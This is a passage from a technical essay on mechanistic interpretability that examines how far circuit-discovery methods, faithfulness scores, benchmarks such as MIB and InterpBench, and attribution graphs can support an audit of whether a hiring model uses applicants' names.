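| Run each circuit on the other's data | Each works only on its own data | Both work on both | One fails even on its own data |

Results will often be mixed, and a single row of the table is rarely enough to explain them. A component that adds nothing in any of these tests might still be the backup for a third component that appears in neither report.

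Suppose, in the hiring audit, changing an applicant's name moves the score by 0.40 (all figures are invented). One analyst reports that head X carries the name, and the other reports head Y. Noising X alone changes the score by 0.02, and noising Y alone changes it by 0.03. If noising both changes it by 0.38, either head can carry the name without the other, and each analyst found half of the mechanism. If noising both changes it by 0.05, the two heads account for an eighth of the effect, and both analysts missed the main route.

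Joint patching is practical for a short list of disputed heads. With 1,000 prompts and a hundred runs per second, testing all 190 pairs among twenty heads takes 32 minutes. For all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, testing the 10,296 pairs takes 29 hours, and testing the 487,344 groups of three takes eight weeks. Mueller accepts that nobody can test every combination and suggests a greedy search as a compromise. The analyst disables the components already found, looks for any that have become important, adds them to the set and repeats.

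### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some researchers would not be troubled by 85 correct circuits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* sets out a pragmatic view, in which an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the model will do or lets people control it. Physics has a precedent, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. The paper also cites a dispute over a method for locating concepts inside a model. Critics said the method could activate normally dormant pathways and so misdescribe the mechanism. Its defenders replied that the explanations still let people predict and control the model's behaviour.

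The opposing view is that an explanation of how a model works should describe what actually happens inside it, and incompatible explanations cannot all do that. Choosing the smallest circuit is a poor solution, because one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* instead suggests stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for every part an explanation leaves out, but concedes that a unique explanation may be unattainable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* takes a middle position, in which each circuit is a real and causally relevant way of doing the task, but no circuit is *the* mechanism.

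Whether disagreement means that one circuit is wrong depends on what the audit claims. A claim that a circuit is present holds even if other circuits exist. A claim about a component's role needs more care, because two interpretations of the same head may fit the data equally well but predict different results in untested applications.

Non-uniqueness is most damaging to a claim that the model does not use some piece of information. The company could file a circuit that does not use the applicant's name and reproduces 99% of the model's rankings, while another circuit that uses the name does equally well. Everything in the filing would be true, but the auditor would still not know whether the model uses the name. To look for the second circuit, the auditor could apply the overlap penalty from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* to pairs of applications that differ only in the name, searching for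 a circuit that avoids the edges in the filing. The auditor could then patch that circuit's edges in the full model, both singly and together, to test whether the score depends on them.

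## What does a faithfulness score show?

A company that files a circuit reproducing 99% of its model's rankings has run some form of faithfulness test, which compares the circuit with the full model. The normalised version also uses the score of a model with every part ablated:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full-model score − fully ablated score)

If the circuit's logit difference is 3.3, the fully ablated model's is 0.5 and the full model's is 4.0, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.80. A circuit scores 0 if it matches the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model. It can score above 1 if it leaves out parts that work against the behaviour, and it scores below 0 if it does worse than the fully ablated model.

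Some studies leave out the fully ablated score and divide 3.3 by 4.0, which gives 0.83. The two measures are close here, but they diverge when the ablated model still scores well. If it scored 3.0, normalised faithfulness would fall to 0.30 while the simple ratio stayed at 0.83.

Averages can hide complete failures. Suppose the analyst tests two prompts, and on each the full model scores 4.0 and the fully ablated model scores 0.5. A circuit that scores 6.6 on the first prompt and 0.0 on the second averages 3.3, so its faithfulness is again 0.80. Calculated separately, its faithfulness is 1.74 on the first prompt, where it scores far above the full model, and −0.14 on the second, where it scores below the fully ablated model.

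### Sufficiency, necessity, completeness and minimality

The formula above tests only whether a circuit is sufficient, meaning that it produces the behaviour with everything else ablated. It does not test whether the circuit is necessary (the rest of the model cannot produce the behaviour without it), complete (it contains every part the model uses for the behaviour) or minimal (it contains no unnecessary parts).

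Two components, A and B, are enough to show how these properties come apart. Every circuit in the table has a faithfulness of 1.

| Circuit | Sufficient | Necessary | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, when either A or B is enough | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A and B, when either is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A and B, when both are needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The whole model, idle parts included | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

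In the second row, completeness and minimality conflict. An auditor who wants to know everything the model uses should put completeness first, although most discovery methods reward small circuits.

### One circuit, many scores

Even a score that measures only sufficiency depends on how the analyst runs the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices: how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths; which replacement values to use; which token positions to ablate; whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it; and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way.

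They then retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had tested it using whole heads, average values and specific token positions, and reported that it recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Substantially higher |
| Use values from single three-name prompts instead of averages | Lower (statistically clear for heads, not for edges) |
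| Stop distinguishing between token positions | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that name the right answer second | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt instead of dividing the averages | Substantially higher |

The last change affects only the arithmetic. Suppose the full model scores 4.0 and 0.1 on two prompts and the circuit scores 3.0 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average score by the full model's gives 85%, while averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 500%, gives 288%.

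Miller and colleagues point out that the published hypothesis is about edges at particular positions, and that the test matching it had a median score well above 100%. Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half could span 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent.

Each of these measures tests the circuit on a slightly different task, so they can differ without one being correct and the rest mistaken. Average values from three-name sentences preserve the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which one. Zeros remove that information, so the circuit has to supply it too.

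The same problem affects models whose workings are fully known. Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights, can produce a model that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge in this model carries useful information only about token positions. These are the same for every input, so replacing the edge's value with one from another input changes nothing, and the edge counts as unnecessary. Replacing the value with zero destroys the information, so the edge counts as essential. An earlier benchmark included edges like this one in the true circuit, but the methods it tested used values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both the true circuit and the methods, ACDC and both of its rivals recovered the circuit perfectly.

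Later work has confirmed this sensitivity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a large gap between edge-level and source-level tests. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) held a set of Greater-Than circuits fixed and changed only the replacement values. Switching from another prompt's values to zeros reversed the order of about half of the pairs of circuits.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

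Comparing discovery methods therefore requires a fixed test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides one that always uses the same prompt pairs, takes replacement values from the corrupted inputs and measures the logit difference. Its four models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. For IOI, a private test set contains names absent from the public data.

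Any single circuit size would be arbitrary, so the benchmark measures faithfulness, f, at ten sizes. These run from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, with k standing for the proportion kept. It then reports two areas:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for methods that find parts which help the model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) increases with any departure from the full model, so lower is better. If faithfulness were 0.5 for circuits with up to half of the edges and 1.5 for larger ones, CPR would be 1, the same as for a perfect method, but CMD would be 0.5.

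In the original comparison, EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average on both measures. Plain EAP, a learned-mask method and the version of EAP-IG that blends activations were competitive. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a later round in which three teams submitted eight methods. The last three rows of the table come from that round, and a dash marks a combination with no result.

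| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small, IOI | CMD, Qwen, IOI | CMD, Llama, multiple choice | CPR, GPT-2 small, IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 2.30 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1.85 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Average of three gradient methods and a learned mask | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | 2.43 |
| EAP-IG with unstable edges removed | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 1.89 |
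| Scores for whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | 2.24 |

Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner, because the best method depends on the metric. It also depends on the model, since exact edge patching and path scoring were among the best methods on GPT-2 small but far behind on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did poorly because it ran so slowly that they had to use fewer examples, and because effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once.

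The benchmark's choice of ablation favours some methods. On IOI with GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it used corrupted values to find circuits and 0.29 when it used averages. This is expected, because the test also uses corrupted values.

These scores also give little weight to circuits of the size that researchers usually publish, which take up 1% or 2% of the range of k. Half of the range belongs to circuits with more than half of the model's edges. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with 2% of the edges and everything with 5% would have a CMD of about 0.03, as good as EAP's on GPT-2 small. The benchmark can rank methods, but a good rank gives an auditor no evidence that a particular small circuit works.

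The two areas also constrain each other. If a set of circuits has a CMD of 0.03, its CPR must lie between 0.97 and 1.03. The averaging method's CPR of 2.43 must therefore come from different circuits, presumably ones chosen because their edges push the model toward the right answer. On average, these circuits produce more than twice the full model's logit difference, so they are a poor description of what the model does.

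The method that removes unstable edges resamples the prompts and drops edges whose scores change sign. In an audit, this could discard an edge that favours some names and penalises others, as averaging signed scores could.

### Which published circuits pass a statistical test?

A score of 87% sounds high, but it means little without a standard of comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the ideal properties of a circuit into three strict tests:

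1. Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the reverse. They allowed the probability to differ from one half by up to 0.1.
2. Independence: with the circuit ablated, the scores of the remaining model should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
3. Minimality: every edge in the circuit should matter. For comparison, they added random paths to the circuit, removed one of the added edges each time and recorded how much the score changed.

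They applied these tests to two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The induction and docstring circuits come from very small models. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, IOI and Greater-Than, failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the Greater-Than circuit's with little loss of faithfulness.

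The equivalence test is an odd measure of quality because it counts how often a circuit outscores the full model, but not by how much. The circuit that scored 6.6 and 0.0 against the full model's 4.0 would pass because it outscores the model half the time, while a circuit that always scored 0.01 below the model would fail, given enough prompts. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often it would miss one. A company could improve its chances of passing by testing fewer prompts.

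The published circuits did much better against random circuits. IOI and Greater-Than were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Ablating any of the four did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. But for IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the circuit with corrupted values did more damage than ablating the entire model. The rest of the model apparently hurts performance once the circuit is ablated, so the damage from ablating a circuit doesn't cleanly measure how necessary it is.

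### Models with known circuits

None of these tests can compare a proposed circuit with the true one, because nobody knows the true circuits of a trained language model. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *InterpBench* by training 86 small transformers to contain circuits chosen in advance. Eighty-five of them implement short programs, and one performs a simplified version of IOI.

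The researchers train the model by swapping a component's activations between inputs. They train the output to change exactly as the program's would if the component is assigned to the circuit, and to stay the same if it isn't. An earlier method omitted the second condition, which let unassigned components influence the answer. Training with both conditions produces weights much more like those of ordinary trained models than compiled weights are, since most compiled weights are zero.

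When the true edges are known, the analyst can calculate AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and chance scores 0.5. On 16 of the models, ACDC did significantly better than plain EAP and two learned-mask methods, but not significantly better than EAP-IG. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. That conclusion is a little strong, because 16 models may be too few to detect a moderate difference.

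They also call the collection a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on such simple models will not succeed on large ones. That does not follow for gradient methods. The gradients in these models were unusually small, possibly because of how the researchers trained them, which could explain why plain EAP did badly. It did much better on the trained models in MIB.

A method that does well on one model may not do well on another, either. Exact edge patching had one of the best CMDs for IOI on GPT-2 small, but on MIB's model with a known IOI circuit, its AUROC was 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random scores. Random noise would be unlikely to produce an AUROC that low, since reversing the ranking would give 0.72. Something systematic probably went wrong, perhaps in how the method treated signs.

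The known circuits used as the answer key are also open to dispute. When Gupta and colleagues ablated with zeros instead of values from other inputs, components outside those circuits affected the output. They note that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable, but also that the circuits may not be entirely correct.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

Discovery methods use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so it matters whether the better circuit scores higher. Geng and colleagues tested this on fourteen tasks, ten from InterpBench and four (IOI, Greater-Than, docstrings and acronyms) from ordinarily trained models. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a learned-mask method 30 times each on every task, producing 1,680 circuits, and matched circuit sizes within each task.

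They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. They measured behaviour on 100 other prompts, usually as the share of answers that agreed with the full model's. For Greater-Than, they counted valid years instead. A pair of circuits is misranked when the one that scores as more faithful behaves worse. The table gives the share of misranked pairs and, in brackets, the average loss in behaviour in percentage points.

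| Method | Trained models, values from other prompts | Trained models, zeros | InterpBench, values from other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 44.1% (4.07) | 7.2% (0.32) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 37.6% (1.44) | 2.5% (0.11) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 39.9% (1.40) | 8.4% (0.34) |
| Learned masks | 13.2% (1.96) | 42.9% (11.75) | 16.2% (0.12) |

On the trained models, faithfulness measured with zeros was not much better than a coin toss, which would misrank half of the pairs, ignoring ties. With values from other prompts, the losses were small. A loss of one or two percentage points on 100 prompts is one or two prompts, so many of these reversals must involve circuits of nearly equal quality. Changing the metric did not solve the problem. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons on the trained models, the worse circuit scored better on all three metrics tested. The loss was five points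 or more in 144 of those, or about 1% of all comparisons.

Some reversals were much larger in a separate experiment, where Geng and colleagues made rival circuits by swapping edges in and out of the reference circuits, without using any discovery method. On one InterpBench task, the rival circuit scored better than the reference circuit on faithfulness measured with zeros in 72% of comparisons, although its answers were on average 61 points worse.

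They blame what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the circuit's components, so a circuit can score highly because it works well with the replacement values. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, the better circuit then scored higher on faithfulness, on both the original prompts and new ones. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair and sometimes restored 80% of the eligible inputs, which makes a reversal less surprising. But in 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of them, typically 17 connections, was enough, though some of those connections may belong in the circuit.

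The measure of behaviour is also an ablation test, because it runs the circuit while replacing the values outside it with values from other prompts. The study therefore shows that two reasonable scores often disagree, but it doesn't establish that one of them identifies the true mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering how the model reaches them.

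Their results also suggest that success with known circuits may not carry over to other models. EAP-IG looks almost ideal on InterpBench, where its circuits matched at least 99.7% of the model's answers on every task and faithfulness misranked few of those circuits. On the trained models, the misranking rate was ten times as high. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but it gives auditors no reason to accept an InterpBench result in place of a test on the model they are auditing.

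### What a high score supports

Suppose the hiring company reports a faithfulness of 0.95 for its circuit. If the test was sound, the circuit recovers 95% of the average difference in the score on the tested applications when everything outside the circuit is set to values from the paired applications. The circuit is therefore nearly sufficient under that one intervention, but the result is not a formal guarantee and may not hold for new kinds of application.

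Circuits that share few edges can score equally well, so the score does not show that a circuit is unique. It is also weak evidence of what any component does. The formula uses only the model's final output, so it gives the same result whether a head matches skills to the job description or responds to the length of the application.

A high score is also no evidence that the model ignores names, because the company's pairs never vary the name. Suppose the name adds 0.4 to the applicant's score through parts outside the circuit, and that effects are additive. The circuit's score, the fully ablated score and the full model's score all rise by 0.4. In the original example, 3.3, 0.5 and 4.0 become 3.7, 0.9 and 4.4, and faithfulness is still 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80, as it would be if the name added 4.0.

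Pairs that differ only in the name would remove this blind spot. But if the model ignores names, as the company hopes to prove, the full model and the fully ablated model have the same score, so the formula divides by zero.

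## What does a circuit leave uncovered?

The company could avoid dividing by zero by reporting the absolute gap between the circuit's score and the model's. Even if that gap were tiny on every pair that differs only in the name, the auditor would still need to know how far the result extends. Applicants will have names that the analyst never tried, the model has parts that the graph doesn't show, and the company may use the same model for other tasks. Coverage therefore has three parts, and each needs its own measure.

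| Coverage of | Question | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | On what share of prompts does the circuit behave like the model? | Upper limit on the failure rate, for a stated population of prompts |
| Components | How much of the computation can the graph show? | Share of the influence on the output that comes from parts the method can identify |
| Behaviours | Do the same parts recur across cases of the behaviour, and do they matter more for it than for other behaviours? | Reuse and the specificity gap |

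### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose an analyst runs a circuit on n independent prompts and it never fails, where failing means giving a score more than 0.1 away from the full model's. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this happening would be

chance of no failures = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 prompts is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049. So if 300 prompts produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

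The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If 300 prompts come from ten templates, and failure depends only on the template, the analyst has effectively run ten tests, which rule out only failure rates above 26%.

The limit also applies only to the population the analyst sampled. Suppose 0.5% of applicants have names from a particular language, and the circuit fails on all of them. The overall failure rate could still be below 1%, and a random sample of 300 applicants has a 22% chance of including none of these names. To make a claim about a small group like this, the analyst needs to test 300 prompts from that group.

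### Prompts that break a circuit

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which the published circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and docstrings do worst. They ran each circuit on a million random pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and measured the KL divergence between its output and the full model's.

The main test was harsh because it combined any clean prompt with any corrupted one. In the worst cases on IOI, the circuit often answered "them". That is a natural continuation of one of the corrupted prompts, "Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to", so the replacement values probably caused part of the failure. A second test is more informative because it matched the pairs as the original studies had, with the same place and object in both IOI sentences.

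| Circuit, matched pairs | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

If the full model puts almost all its probability on one answer, a divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 55%. At 2.49 the probability is 8%, and at 8.83 it is about one in 7,000. In one of the worst IOI cases, Jacob and Stephen have fun at a house, and then Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The full model correctly predicts "Stephen" as the recipient, while the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence.

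uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many bad cases involved romantic objects such as a kiss or a necklace, and suggest that parts outside the circuit become active in those contexts. That can't be the whole explanation, because two of the ten worst matched cases involve a basketball. In four of the ten, the corrupted sentence also happened to share a name with the clean one, so some of the failures may come from imperfect corruption. The dataset had only eight objects, and nobody knows how the circuit would do on others.

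The Greater-Than circuit did best, although it had failed all three of Shi and colleagues' statistical tests. Even on its ten worst pairs, its most likely answers were valid years. But the study only drew prompts at random and picked out the worst, so a deliberate search might find larger failures in any of the three circuits.

### From one variant to another

An analyst can also find a circuit with one type of prompt and test it on another. Rai, Geva and Yao did this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) for IOI, addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeated pattern) and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt describes several objects in boxes and the model has to name the object in one of them.

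The researchers wrote 32 variants that changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter but kept the task the same. For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges and tested the circuit on 200 new prompts. They then tested it on related variants. The loss from using variant i's circuit on variant j is

loss = faithfulness of j's own circuit on j − faithfulness of i's circuit on j

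A transfer counted as a failure if the loss exceeded the random variation in the scores. The table combines results from GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but not every model was tested on every task.

| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
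| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits transferred both ways in fewer than a third of the 136 pairs, but 172 of the 272 individual transfers (63%) succeeded. Three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals are weak evidence about tasks in general. Some of the drops in faithfulness were large. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

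Edge overlap poorly predicted which circuits would transfer. The median overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer.

Putting every variant into one dataset can hide the problem. Rai and colleagues found a circuit in Llama for an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as that of the circuits found for each task separately. But the separate circuits scored −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 28% in both. A high score on a mixed set of résumés could likewise come from several mechanisms that the filing presents as one.

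The researchers propose sorting the prompts into groups with similar edge scores before looking for circuits. The grouping separated the variants in all seven pairs that did not transfer in either direction. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones, so the method seems to detect only the clearest differences.

The number of mechanisms a task has also depends on how different two circuits must be to count as separate. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored every edge of Gemma-2-2B on 64 kinds of addition problem, one for each combination of lengths from one to eight digits. The problems formed about five families when linked by edge rankings that correlated at 0.6 or higher, but one family when the cut-off was 0.4. The differences between families seem to matter in practice, because problems with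 the longer number first fell into a different family from those with it second, and the model's accuracy could differ by more than 20% between the two orders.

### What the graph cannot show

A graph of heads and MLP blocks usually has one node per component, shared across token positions. Suppose an edge in the hiring model raises the applicant's score by 0.3 through the name at the top of the application and lowers it by 0.3 through the same name in a reference. A method that sums effects over positions gives the edge an attribution score of zero. Even if the edge enters the circuit, the graph doesn't show which part of the application it responds to.

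The graph also doesn't show what a component represents. Li and Subramani point to superposition, the tendency of networks to represent more features than they have dimensions. (A feature is a pattern in the activations that often corresponds to a recognisable concept.) Two tasks that use different features of the same head will therefore both have that head in their circuits. In the hiring model, a head that carries information about qualifications could also carry the name. The filing would list the head correctly but wouldn't show whether it carries the name, which is what matters to the auditor.

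Some components never enter the graph because another component performs their function on the tested prompts. Patching in both directions finds some of these components, and Chen and colleagues provide a misalignment score to check that the two directions use comparable scales. Even with this check, patching can still miss a pure backup head.

A small circuit can also pass an easy test while most of the model remains unexplained. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimated which subgraph of a given size best reproduces a model's output. They found that a small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, can reproduce the most likely next tokens. Passing a test that checks only the top answer is therefore little evidence that a circuit explains the smaller differences that can determine an applicant's rank.

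### How much do feature graphs explain?

Splitting components into features addresses some of these problems. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. It replaces the model's MLP blocks with a trained substitute that has 30 million features, few of which are active at once. For a single prompt, an attribution graph then shows how the active features affect each other and the next token.

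The replacement does not reproduce the original activations exactly. To make up the difference, the graph includes error nodes, which affect the output but have no interpretation. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes two measures of how much the features explain:

- Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or from the prompt's tokens instead of error nodes. The average gives more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. (This is narrower than completeness as a property of a circuit.)
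- Replacement is the share of the routes from the prompt to the output that pass only through features.

Replacement is usually lower than completeness because a route can meet an error node at any step. If every node got 80% of its input from features or tokens, completeness would be 0.80, but a three-step route would avoid error nodes only 51% of the time (0.8³). On one example prompt that Anthropic published, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61, so error nodes supplied a fifth of the weighted input and lay on about two-fifths of the routes, weighted by strength.

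Even a graph with perfect scores would leave some of the model's behavior unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues copy the attention patterns from the original model and treat them as fixed, so their graphs don't explain why a head attended to one word and not another. If an applicant's name made the model attend less to the work history, the graph would show the weaker signal from the work history but not its cause. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) also defines the graphs as containing only active features, so a feature that the name had switched off would not appear.

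Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the share is hard to quantify. The cases in their paper are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic adds that the method misses much of the computation even on short, simple prompts. The one-quarter figure is a rough judgement by the people who built the method, using prompts they chose, so it does not estimate how often an auditor would succeed. A comparable figure for later models or tools is hard to find.

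### Does a circuit belong to its task?

A circuit can cover many prompts and still explain little of the behaviour it is named after. Li and Subramani tested this with six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They ran both EAP-IG and RelP on five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. They applied their usual selection rule to 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the parts that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts, and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

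Two quantities summarise the results:

reuse = average share of a prompt's top 10% that is also in the task circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other tasks' circuits

If ablating the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 percentage points, and ablating one of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 on average, the specificity gap is 2 points.

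| Parts | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent across prompts but barely specific to their task, while circuits made of neurons were specific but changed from one prompt to the next. A neuron circuit could still be important, since ablating the few neurons that did recur usually hurt performance, but on IOI ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

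The high reuse of components partly reflects how few MLP blocks the models have. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Each model has only 26 MLP blocks, and each circuit contains about 23 components (the top 10%), so any two circuits made up mostly of MLP blocks were almost certain to overlap. Across all five models, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task averaged only 0.23.

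One objection is that ablating a whole MLP block is so disruptive that it would damage almost any task. Li and Subramani replaced the ablated outputs with zeros in their main experiments, but replacing them with averages led to the same conclusions. For each pair of tasks, they also ablated the components that belonged to only one of the two circuits. Ablating those found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so some components seem to specialise. Ablating those found only in another task's circuit harmed the remaining tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

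In Gemma-2-2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, so features did not combine the strengths of components and neurons either.

A model may use the same general-purpose components for many tasks, so finding them in several circuits is not necessarily a fault in the method. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. If a company's hiring circuit contained the same 17 components, the auditor would learn little about hiring from them.

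### Long answers and agents

Most of these experiments use short prompts and measure a one-token answer. The hiring model's score also comes from a single point in the text, which makes it easier to analyse than a written assessment would be, but the model's prompts are harder to analyse because they are long. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether generated code is correct, keeps at most 8,192 feature nodes and skips any prompt longer than 550 characters. This limit is about 90 words, far less than a typical résumé and job description.

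A long answer needs either a separate analysis for each token or a way to combine tokens. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one graph for each step in the model's written reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* traces selected tokens and combines them into graphs for whole sentences, so the choice of tokens affects what the analyst can find. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* learns features that describe a whole turn of a conversation, and tests its graphs on 300 conversations with two, four or six turns. These methods make longer texts manageable, but a summary of a sentence or turn can omit the one word through which a name had its effect.

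Agents are harder still, because each action changes the input to the next. If a circuit chooses the same action as the full model 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it would match the model on all 50 actions of a 50-action task only 61% of the time. After the first difference, the circuit and the model might be working on different files or web pages, so a comparison on the original prompts would no longer apply. Success on short templates is therefore weak evidence about an agent, even if the agent uses the same model.

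### Finding no name component

Suppose the company's analyst now takes 300 random applications, changes only the name in each, and patches every head and MLP block. No component changes the score by more than 0.05 on any pair. The company concludes that the model does not use names.

The result implies that a component exceeds 0.05 on at most about 1% of such input pairs. If the company receives 100,000 applications, that allows about 1,000 exceptions, which could all involve the same group of names. If the analyst chose replacement names from a list of common ones, the limit doesn't apply to uncommon names.

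The components could also have a larger effect together than any of them has alone. Twenty heads that each changed the score by 0.04 would all pass, but together they could change it by 0.80. Two heads that can replace each other might each show no effect when tested alone. Splitting the model into features would not rule out a larger effect, because the name could act through error nodes or by changing the attention patterns.

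The test covers only one behaviour, the score. If the same model also writes summaries for recruiters, the name could affect the wording of a summary without changing the score. Finding a component that handles names in another task would not establish whether this happens, since Li and Subramani's results show how many components different tasks share.

Lindsey and colleagues make a similar point about safety audits. They say that when an audit using their methods finds no problems, this should provide only "a very modest update" against the view that a model is dangerous, because the methods could easily have missed something.

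The analyst could also compare the model's scores within each of the same 300 pairs without patching anything. If no pair's scores differed by more than 0.05, the same 1% limit would apply to the combined effect of every component, including any that the graph cannot show. The circuit would add to this simpler test only if it supported a conclusion about names or applications outside the sample.

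## What do auditors require of evidence?

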